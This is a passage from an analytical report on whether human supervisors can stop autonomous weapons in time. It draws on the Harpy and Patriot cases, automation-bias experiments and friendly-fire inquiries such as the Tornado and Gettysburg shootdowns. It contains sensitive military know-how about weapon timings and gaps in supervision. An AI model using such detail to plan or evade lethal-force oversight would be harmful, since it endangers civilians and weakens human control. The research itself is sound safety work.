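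The last assumption, that nobody can call back a shot in flight, does not hold for some weapons. Scharre describes an example from NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E crews set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia, and one launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers using an infrared camera in its nose. The crew still had not found the radar 12 seconds before impact, when the picture became clearer and showed what seemed to be a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the clear outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

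The veto window in this case stayed open long after launch. The officer took about nine seconds to change the weapon's course after the picture became clearer. If the picture had become clear only six seconds before impact, the same delay would have let the weapon hit the church. He was also unusually well placed to step in because he was already steering the weapon by hand, so he was watching the right picture and did not have to take over from a machine. The episode is good evidence that a person can prevent a first wrongful attack with a late abort, but it is weaker evidence of what a supervisor could do when the weapon normally guides itself.

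### Single-use and reusable weapons

The number of shots a weapon carries determines how much a late stop can achieve. If *M* is 1, the formula gives either no attack or one attack. A stop that comes after the shot prevents no attacks, because the weapon has destroyed itself along with its target.

Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, two that exist and two drones he invented for the comparison. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software, so the same fault could make any of them mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar.

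| Weapon | How it finds a target | Most wrong attacks before a person has to act again | What a stop after the first wrong attack can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar | One | Targets of missiles not yet launched |
| Harpy loitering munition | Searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | One | Targets of munitions not yet launched |
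| Drone that asks for approval | Searches a wide area, then waits for an operator to approve each target | One | Targets of its remaining missiles |
| Drone that attacks without approval | Searches a wide area and attacks what it finds | As many as it has missiles | Targets of its remaining missiles, if a stop order can reach it |

HARM is an American missile that homes in on radar signals. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* (2020) lists its speed as supersonic, and Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, drawing on a later book by Scharre, gives its range as about 55 miles. The missile has little time to search, and its seeker has a narrow field of view, so if the crew uses it properly, it should hit only the radar they intended. A wrong target would have to be in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active.

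A HARM can still go astray. During the same air war, one destroyed an empty house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*. CBS News reported that no one was hurt and that NATO commanders would consider how to make such events less likely. Switching off the aircraft's remaining missiles after the explosion would not have saved the house, and NATO's review could only affect later launches.

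The Harpy can also make at most one wrong attack, but it searches for longer and over a wider area, so it is more likely to come across something that its software mistakes for an enemy radar. Its crew knows only roughly where the enemy's radars may be and cannot check the surroundings of the one the Harpy will strike. Since nobody can recover a Harpy after launch, Scharre treats launching one as a decision to use lethal force. The last dependable chance to prevent a wrong attack may therefore come before take-off, hours before the weapon selects a target.

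Scharre wrote that it may not be possible to recall a Harpy in flight. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the weapon's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "Fire and Forget" and lists no abort function. By contrast, IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a loitering munition with an endurance of nine hours that a remote operator supervises and can abort. IAI's Mini Harpy can operate with an operator in the loop or fully autonomously, and the company lists an "abort and re-attack capability" for it. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, an academic report, also distinguishes the Harpy from the many loitering munitions whose operators can stop a strike if battlefield conditions change.

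An abort function gives the operator of a single-use weapon useful time to stop an attack. He may not need to see a mistake on his screen first. If a Harop has been circling for an hour and he learns that a friendly convoy has entered the area, he can call the weapon off before it selects a target. If the mistake happens in the dive itself, he has only as long as the dive lasts, and IAI's brochures do not give the latest point at which an abort still works.

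A stop after the first attack is much more useful for the reusable drones. The drone that needs approval has a safeguard between attacks. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, because each attack needs its own decision and one failure does not automatically lead to another. An operator who mistakenly approves one wrong target can still refuse the next.

Scharre suggests that the drone that attacks without approval might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam for thousands of miles. Its attacks could be far apart, so even a slow shutdown is valuable. Suppose that the drone carries four missiles, finds a new target every 20 minutes and launches its first missile one minute after selecting a target. The missile hits a civilian radar a minute later, and headquarters needs another five minutes to understand the report and send a stop order. The order takes effect seven minutes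 after the drone selected the radar, well before the second launch, so it prevents the other three attacks.

A stop order works only if the drone can receive it. A drone that can receive a stop order and has someone watching it is, in effect, a supervised weapon. Designers may leave out supervision because they expect the enemy to jam the radio. In that case, the weapon that could carry out the most further attacks is also the hardest to stop, because jamming would block the stop order too.

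Counting attacks can also understate the importance of the first one. Scharre warns that a state might send an autonomous drone to patrol during a crisis, and that the drone could fire at a genuine enemy radar before any political leader has decided to start fighting. A stop order might keep the drone from firing its remaining missiles, but the other side might already be preparing to retaliate for the first.

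### Many weapons with the same flaw

Identical weapons running the same software are likely to share its faults. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. He argues that a thousand copies of a program might all make exactly the same mistake in the same way, which a thousand soldiers would be extremely unlikely to do. The contrast is weaker when the soldiers all rely on the same targeting software, since they may all accept the same wrong label on their screens.

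Suppose an army installs a faulty update on 20 sentry robots, each with the timings used earlier and ten bursts of ammunition. If all 20 select a wrong target at the same moment and the error is visible only at impact, each fires three bursts before a stop takes effect at 9 seconds, for a total of 60 if one order stops every robot. If the operator has to stop them one by one and each additional robot takes another 3 seconds, the total is 172 out of a possible 200. The first eight robots fire between three and ten bursts each, and the other twelve use up their ammunition before the operator gets to them. Even an instant shutdown of the whole fleet at the first visible impact would come after 20 bursts, one from each robot.

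The result is much better if the robots do not all meet a wrong target together. Suppose only one encounters farm workers that night, and the next would do so an hour later. An order that disables all 20 within that hour prevents every attack by the other 19, including the first attack each would have made. The same is true of single-use weapons. If an air force stops launching Harpies after one hits the wrong radar, it saves whatever the next one would have hit.

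A shutdown after one weapon's error can therefore prevent a first attack by another weapon, if someone realises they share the flaw. But a single wrong attack can look like an isolated accident. Scharre points out that policymakers might reasonably consider a weapon safe if tests showed a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces. Over a million encounters, that rate would produce about 100 such attacks. If commanders switched off only the weapon responsible each time, most of the 100 could still happen, even with a working switch on every weapon. Disabling the whole fleet after the first error would prevent far more, but would also leave every base without its sentries while engineers looked for the fault.

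An automatic limit would not have to wait for a commander to make that choice. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the main US share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes, American regulators pursued circuit breakers that halt trading if prices fall too quickly. An army could similarly make its sentries shut down if together they fired more than, say, five bursts in a minute. Such a rule could remove most of the human delay, but it would still allow the first five bursts, and a large enemy assault could trigger it just when the base needed the guns. Scharre adds that war has no outside regulator to enforce a pause, as a stock market does.

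When a crew launches single-use weapons in quick succession, many may be in the air before the first one reveals a shared flaw. The American company AeroVironment makes a one-way attack drone called Red Dragon, designed to work with very "limited user interaction", according to TWZ's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*. SOFX's *Army buys Red Dragon strike drone as lethal autonomy rules remain undefined* gives it a range of more than 248 miles and a launch rate of up to five drones a minute. Suppose the first drone takes ten minutes to reach its target, and its impact is the first visible sign of the flaw. A crew launching at the full rate would have launched about 50 drones by then.

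Stopping the launcher at that point would prevent further launches, but each drone already in the air would need a recall order before it reached its target. US defence officials have said that a human should remain on the loop for lethal decisions, but SOFX reports that there is no public guidance on how this applies to Red Dragon's navigation and target classification once its communications are degraded.

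## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

In the sentry example, the operator spent most of the stopping time noticing the error, judging it and pressing the switch. Psychologists and engineers have mostly studied these steps separately, usually with students, drivers and members of the public. Their experiments show what makes people slower or less accurate, but not how many seconds someone supervising a gun would take.

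### Long watches

Radar operators in the Second World War performed worse as a watch went on. To find out how long a watch should last, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had operators look for infrequent signals on a simulated radar display. In a two-hour session, the decline was most marked after 30 minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a study of heart activity and attention. Later researchers found a decline after as little as five minutes in some tasks. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites an experiment in which target detection fell by 15 percent within 30 minutes of monotonous work.

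Reaction times also tend to get longer as a watch goes on, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. A slower reaction by the sentry's operator adds to the stopping time. Missing the error altogether is worse, because the operator then gives no stop order.

*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* sets out psychologists' two main explanations for the decline. One is that general arousal drops as the watch goes on, and the other is that constant watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. A bored operator might benefit from something to do, but an exhausted one needs a rest. Researchers have studied breaks as a remedy, and a base with enough staff could rotate its operators every half hour.

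These experiments measured accuracy and speed, often in simple laboratory tasks, but not whether people were willing to intervene. The participants also knew what signal to look for, whereas a targeting error has no fixed appearance. On a thermal camera, a man carrying a rifle looks much the same as a man carrying a shovel. If a robot sentry sounded an alarm whenever it selected a target, the operator would not have to watch an empty fence for hours, but he would still have to work out after each alarm whether the robot had picked the right person.

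### Accepting the machine's choice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice from a machine, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The sentry's operator makes an error of omission if he lets the gun fire at the farmer because nothing on the screen suggests a fault.

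In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested for automation bias while designing controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike, too many for a controller to check by hand when a new target appeared. A computer could list the missiles able to reach the target, but it was less clear whether the computer should also recommend one.

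The participants were 64 engineering students who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student had to choose a missile for a new target from a printed table, once with the computer's recommendations marked and once without. Half of the students had access to intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

The students decided faster with the recommendations, whether the advice was right or wrong. The recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy, but students given a wrong one made significantly more errors than those given a right one. A designer who measured only decision time would have counted the recommendations as an improvement. Cummings and Guerlain left the recommendations out of the next prototype, which listed the available missiles and let the controller choose.

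The researchers also warned about designs in which the computer chooses and the controller can only approve or veto the choice within a limited time. A controller who has skipped the earlier steps of the decision may accept the computer's choice even if it is wrong. A supervised sentry has a similar design. Still, this was a small test done on paper, and it used students because the missile had no trained controllers yet.

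Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in a simulated drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's answers were random.

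| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot gave its opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Time pressure can't explain the reversals, because participants could study the returning image for as long as they liked. They never learned whether the robot had been right, so they had little chance of discovering that it was guessing. Participants who kept their first answer had been more confident in it, averaging about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed theirs. Someone who is unsure what he saw half a minute ago has some reason to listen to a second opinion, so the experiment is better evidence about an operator with a blurred picture than about one who can clearly see a shovel. Holbrook and colleagues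 add that their task does not resemble real military target identification and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

The participants were more reluctant to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. A supervisor who has recognised the farmer as a civilian may be similarly reluctant to change that judgement. The experiment measured accuracy and willingness to go against the robot, but the robot never acted by itself, so participants did not have to stop it before it fired.

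Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did set a time limit in a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

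Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for people who knew somewhat more and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits.

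Participants who changed their answers were not always wrong to do so, since the machine's advice was sometimes right. The experiment measured accuracy and willingness to change an answer, but not how quickly members of the public would stop a machine. Participants also gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. The operator of a sentry robot usually sees the robot's choice first, such as a farmer already marked as an intruder, and may never form an independent view.

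### Taking over from an automated car

Researchers have studied the last step, acting, most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. They were also faster when they were not holding a device or looking away from the road, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal or no signal.

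A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that take-over alerts shortened the time drivers took to resume control by 64.7 percent. Displays projected into the driver's line of sight shortened it by 14.8 percent.

The 64.7 percent reduction can't be assumed to apply to the sentry operator's stopping time. A car can alert its driver when it detects that it has reached the limits of its software, or the driver can see an obstacle ahead. A sentry that misidentifies a farmer as an intruder detects no problem, so it does not alert the operator to its error. Even if it announces every target, the operator has to judge a stranger's identity and intentions from a distance, which is harder than recognising a stationary lorry.

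Drivers and sentry operators also face different consequences. A driver who does nothing may die in the crash, and braking too early usually does little harm. The sentry's operator is probably in no danger from the gun, but stopping it without cause could let a real attacker through the fence. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a driver's ability to take over and the motivation to do so, and an operator's motives could easily slow him down. On the other hand, pressing a stop button is simpler than steering a car out of trouble, so the final movement may take less time.

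Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), also noted in a lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the participants knew they were in an experiment and that the pooled studies measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they then drove. The pooled figures were averages, so some drivers may have been much slower, and those are the ones likely to crash.

### One operator and many machines

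Armed forces want one person to supervise more machines. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, describes two programmes run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In one, a single mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without working communications. The other considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. The people in charge would set goals and limits, authorize actions and deal with exceptions, while the machines controlled their own movements.

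Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used a simulation to estimate how many drones one person can handle. Simple estimates count only the time the operator spends on each drone and the time the drone can then manage alone. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a drone spends waiting because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that it needs attention. This reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67 percent, and the main cause was operators' failure to notice.

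Greater automation reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a system that called on the operator only for exceptions, the number still fell by 36 percent, from 12 to between seven and eight in the same illustration. These figures are a model's predictions, not measurements of trained crews. The model also fits drones that need help better than it fits armed ones. A drone waiting for a new route may lose only time, but an autonomous weapon that has picked the wrong target can attack before its operator notices.

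Taking over from an automated system is demanding. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, points to two common problems when control passes between a person and a machine. People who have had little to do may be slow to intervene, and they may misunderstand which mode the machine is in. An operator with ten sentries who saw a burst of fire on one screen might have to work out whether that sentry was firing by itself or under a colleague's control before stepping in.

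Experiments on swarms often isolate one part of this work. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watch a seven-second clip of moving drones in four colours. One drone disappears, and participants report its colour and rate their mental workload. The task measures how accurately people track a swarm, not whether they would stop the right drone. The researchers did not intend it to model real failures, which software could often flag.

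Dividing work sensibly among supervisors can help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs to fix a nursing robot's failures. The pairs resolved significantly more failures within the time limit when software estimated what each person could handle and assigned the failures accordingly. The clock started when the system reported a failure to one of them, so the results exclude the time people would need to notice a failure themselves. A base could use similar software to pass a sentry's alarm to whichever operator is free.

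### Training and displays

The best evidence that soldiers may do better than the public comes from cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 of them the aircraft task (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covered the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

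The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures seem low partly because they are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those with correct advice. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the young members of the public.

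Training is a plausible reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, scored higher in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later. The model adjusted for AI background and practice scores, but not for every other difference between the two groups. The cadets were also students answering a survey, not trained weapon operators at work.

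Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would mean that training does nothing to stop people from wrongly overruling a machine. However, the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would then count as rejecting correct advice, and the real rate would be lower. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the roughly 519 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice, since 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received advice in about 44 percent of them.

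The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore doesn't show how often cadets would fail to stop a weapon that gave no sign of a mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of aircraft that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

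Better displays can reduce how much an operator has to remember and search for. Cummings describes a Tomahawk interface that shows missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's remaining fuel and time of impact. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports a series of studies with expert participants. In the first, drone operators had to compare technical readings by hand with a manufacturer's checklist while flying a mission. The researchers then tried a new form that marked faults in orange and red. These warnings suit faults that a machine can measure, such as falling oil pressure. A sentry weapon may show normal readings while aiming at a farmer, so its operator would gain more from a sharper picture.

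### Missed errors and needless stops

An operator who stops the sentry at every doubt catches more errors but also stops it needlessly more often. Suppose the sentry selects 1,000 targets over several months, ten of them wrong, and the operator always has time to stop the gun before it fires. The percentages below are invented.

| Operator | Wrong targets he stops | Right targets he stops | Wrong attacks prevented | Wrong attacks missed | Needless stops |
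|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to stop | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 99 |
| Reluctant to stop | 50% | 1% | 5 | 5 | About 10 |
| Quick to stop, with a clearer picture | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1 | About 10 |

The quick operator prevents four more wrong attacks than the reluctant one but makes 89 more needless stops. Of his 108 stops, 99 are needless. His commander might well tell him to trust the machine more, even though he protects farmers better than the reluctant operator does. An order to be less cautious would only make him perform like the reluctant operator. With a clearer picture, he could prevent the same nine attacks without most of the needless stops. A tired operator would do worse in any row of the table. If detection fell by 15 percent, the quick operator would prevent between seven and eight wrong attacks instead of nine.

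Fear of blame may make operators reluctant to stop the gun. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. Under supervised operation, the gun fires unless the operator acts to stop it. An operator who stops the gun during a real attack may therefore expect more blame than one who lets it shoot a farmer. Participants in Holbrook's experiments were instead reluctant to fire at people they had taken for civilians, but they had to decide to fire, and the sentry's operator doesn't.

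The trade-off gets harder as the machine improves. If only one of the 1,000 targets is wrong, the quick operator still makes about 100 needless stops and has a 90 percent chance of preventing the wrong attack. He could go months without a justified stop. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

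A more accurate sentry may still be safer overall. If it picks one wrong target in 1,000 and its operator never intervenes, it carries out one wrong attack. The less accurate sentry picks ten wrong targets, and it also carries out one wrong attack if the quick operator stops the other nine. But that result requires him to stay alert for months and his commander to tolerate 99 needless stops.

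## Accidents with automatic air-defence weapons

Soldiers and sailors have supervised highly automated air-defence weapons for decades, and these weapons have sometimes hit their own side. In the cases below, people were at the controls or standing beside the weapon when it fired. Official inquiries later tried to establish what these people had seen, how long they had to act and whether they could have stopped the attack.

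### How a Patriot battery fires

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A radar tracks objects in the sky, a computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van watches the results on a screen. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the system since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, which keeps an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can abort a missile in flight.

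Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its computer has many more chances to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when operators could not carry out every step of an engagement in time to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the war left the Army too confident in the automatic mode.

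### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery queried the object with its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, as their rules allowed.

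The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A pause could therefore have prevented this first wrongful attack, even if nobody in the van had identified the object. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the computer's classification had been right, the crew might also have been killed because they paused.

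The board listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown it. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw too little of the surrounding air traffic. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them.

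A faster off-switch would not have solved any of these problems, because the crew could already have prevented the launch. The symbol, the missing IFF reply and their training all led them to go ahead. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

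The public accounts do not make clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests someone authorised the shot. Hawley instead traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode.

### How long the crews had

Hawley had earlier given a much shorter time for the Tornado decision. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around its users.)

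The RAF's figure of about a minute is better supported than Hawley's. Its board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. Hawley mentioned his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and cited no source. He may have measured from a later point, such as when the computer recommended firing.

A later advocacy article, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, uses the shorter figure differently, treating the 10 seconds as the whole time from detecting the Tornado to hitting it. The article also gives a general estimate for Patriot and for Aegis, the US Navy's automated air-defence system for ships.

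| Reported time to intervene | Case or weapon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About one minute | Patriot crew, Tornado | RAF inquiry |
| Less than 10 seconds | Patriot crew, Tornado | Hawley; no source given |
| "Low single-digit seconds" | Aegis and Patriot in general | Americans for Responsible Innovation; no source given |

A few seconds is plausible when a fast missile is close, but without a source, readers can't tell which engagements the last estimate covers.

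Either figure for the Tornado is longer than the 6-second stopping time in the sentry example, so the crew probably had time to halt the engagement if they had doubted the symbol. In a full minute, they might also have been able to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see.

### Why the first shootdown did not prevent the second

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready". Like the arming switches on Foster-Miller's robot, this safeguard worked before an attack.

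On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile, and that radar interference had created a false track. The officer in charge of the engagement at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

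The officer could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because he didn't, arguing that he had enough evidence at the time. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew even knew they had hit an aircraft. In his account, the abort function was of little use because everyone involved believed the missile was flying towards a real threat.

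Other accounts of the error differ. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the aircraft itself had been classified as a ballistic missile, and Hawley said the same in 2007. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* cited the military's public summary, which said that two batteries misidentified the jet and soldiers violated launch procedures. The summary did not explain how. If Hawley's later account is right, better IFF equipment might not have helped, because the crew were reacting to a track that did not belong to any aircraft.

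When commanders introduced the standby rule, they knew that a Patriot had shot down a friendly aircraft, but the inquiries had not yet established why. The British and American findings on the Tornado came out more than a year later, in May 2004. The rule relied on someone noticing the next mistake before switching a launcher to ready. It did not make the computer's classifications more reliable or give crews a better picture of the sky. It also created a new danger, because ordering a launcher to ready in automatic mode now had the effect of ordering it to fire.

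The Air Force responded much more strictly to the second shootdown, barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. US Patriots did not fire again during the invasion. The restriction may have prevented a third mistake, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to wait for approval. Iraq launched no more of them for Patriot to intercept, so the coalition never found out how much protection it had given up.

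### Hawley's findings on Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

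They concluded that the problem had begun years before the war. A series of tests had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified objects, but the Army had not accounted for this in its training or operating procedures. Crews practised fixed drills instead of learning to judge unclear cases, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had admitted that officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

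Such training encourages automation bias. Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He doubts that better training would solve the whole problem, because people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours and then stepping in at short notice.

The crews still had some reason to trust the computer. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the invasion. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the other two killed three airmen. A crew that always followed the system's firing recommendations would have been right about 82 percent of the time.

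Even a very accurate computer could produce this result, because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign, or more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile engaged. If the computer mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would still produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board therefore recommended more operator control over Patriot's engagements, better IFF, and a fuller picture of nearby aircraft.

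The Army later changed the software and the chain of command, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software and a new command post. The test crews had not met their training goals, so the result does not show how a well-trained crew would have performed. In 2017 he wrote that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

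Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, so he may have been inclined to see the accidents as confirmation. Some of his evidence comes from classified reports that outsiders cannot check. Ding (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys software. He argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the Patriot shootdowns and to the 1988 accident in which the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, though he accepts that human error played a part. The two explanations are compatible, because Hawley also traces the crews' mistakes to earlier decisions by designers and software engineers. Better software would have given the crews fewer false targets to catch.

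### Two jets in one minute

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. The jet was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the accident based on the Navy's investigation report.

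The two people in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit, and rescuers later recovered them. The second crew saw the explosion and were close to ejecting when the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The War Zone does not mention anyone on the ship aborting that missile, so the near miss is not evidence that a stop order worked.

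The Gettysburg uses Aegis, but the Navy's investigators described both launches as the commanding officer's decision, so a person was in the loop. The crew ignored or did not hear calls for a ceasefire. It is unclear whether the calls came before the first launch or between the two. To save the second jet with a ceasefire, someone on the ship would have had to recognise the first mistake, get the order through and see it carried out in about a minute.

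The crew had poor information about the aircraft around them. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the carrier group's radar aircraft was having problems with its radar. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed several times in the preceding hours and days. The IFF system was not working either, and the sailors on watch did not know this. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

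The investigators held the commanding officer responsible and judged that people at several levels could have prevented the attack. Navy officials said that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis since the accident. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had also fired after missing an IFF reply, while cut off from much of the information about nearby aircraft, and the same weaknesses contributed to the Navy's accident more than 20 years later.

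### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, was one of eight in a row, spaced about 20 metres apart.

Early reports made the gun sound out of control. The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that a computerised gun had sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried to stop it. ITWeb reported speculation about a computer error and quoted Richard Young, the head of a defence company, who said he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s.

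South Africa's defence minister gave parliament a different account a few days later (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). He said the gun was in manual mode, and the crew had aimed it at a target on the ground and clamped the barrels in place. The gun jammed, technicians repaired it, and the crew resumed firing. The gun then swung left, along the row of other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

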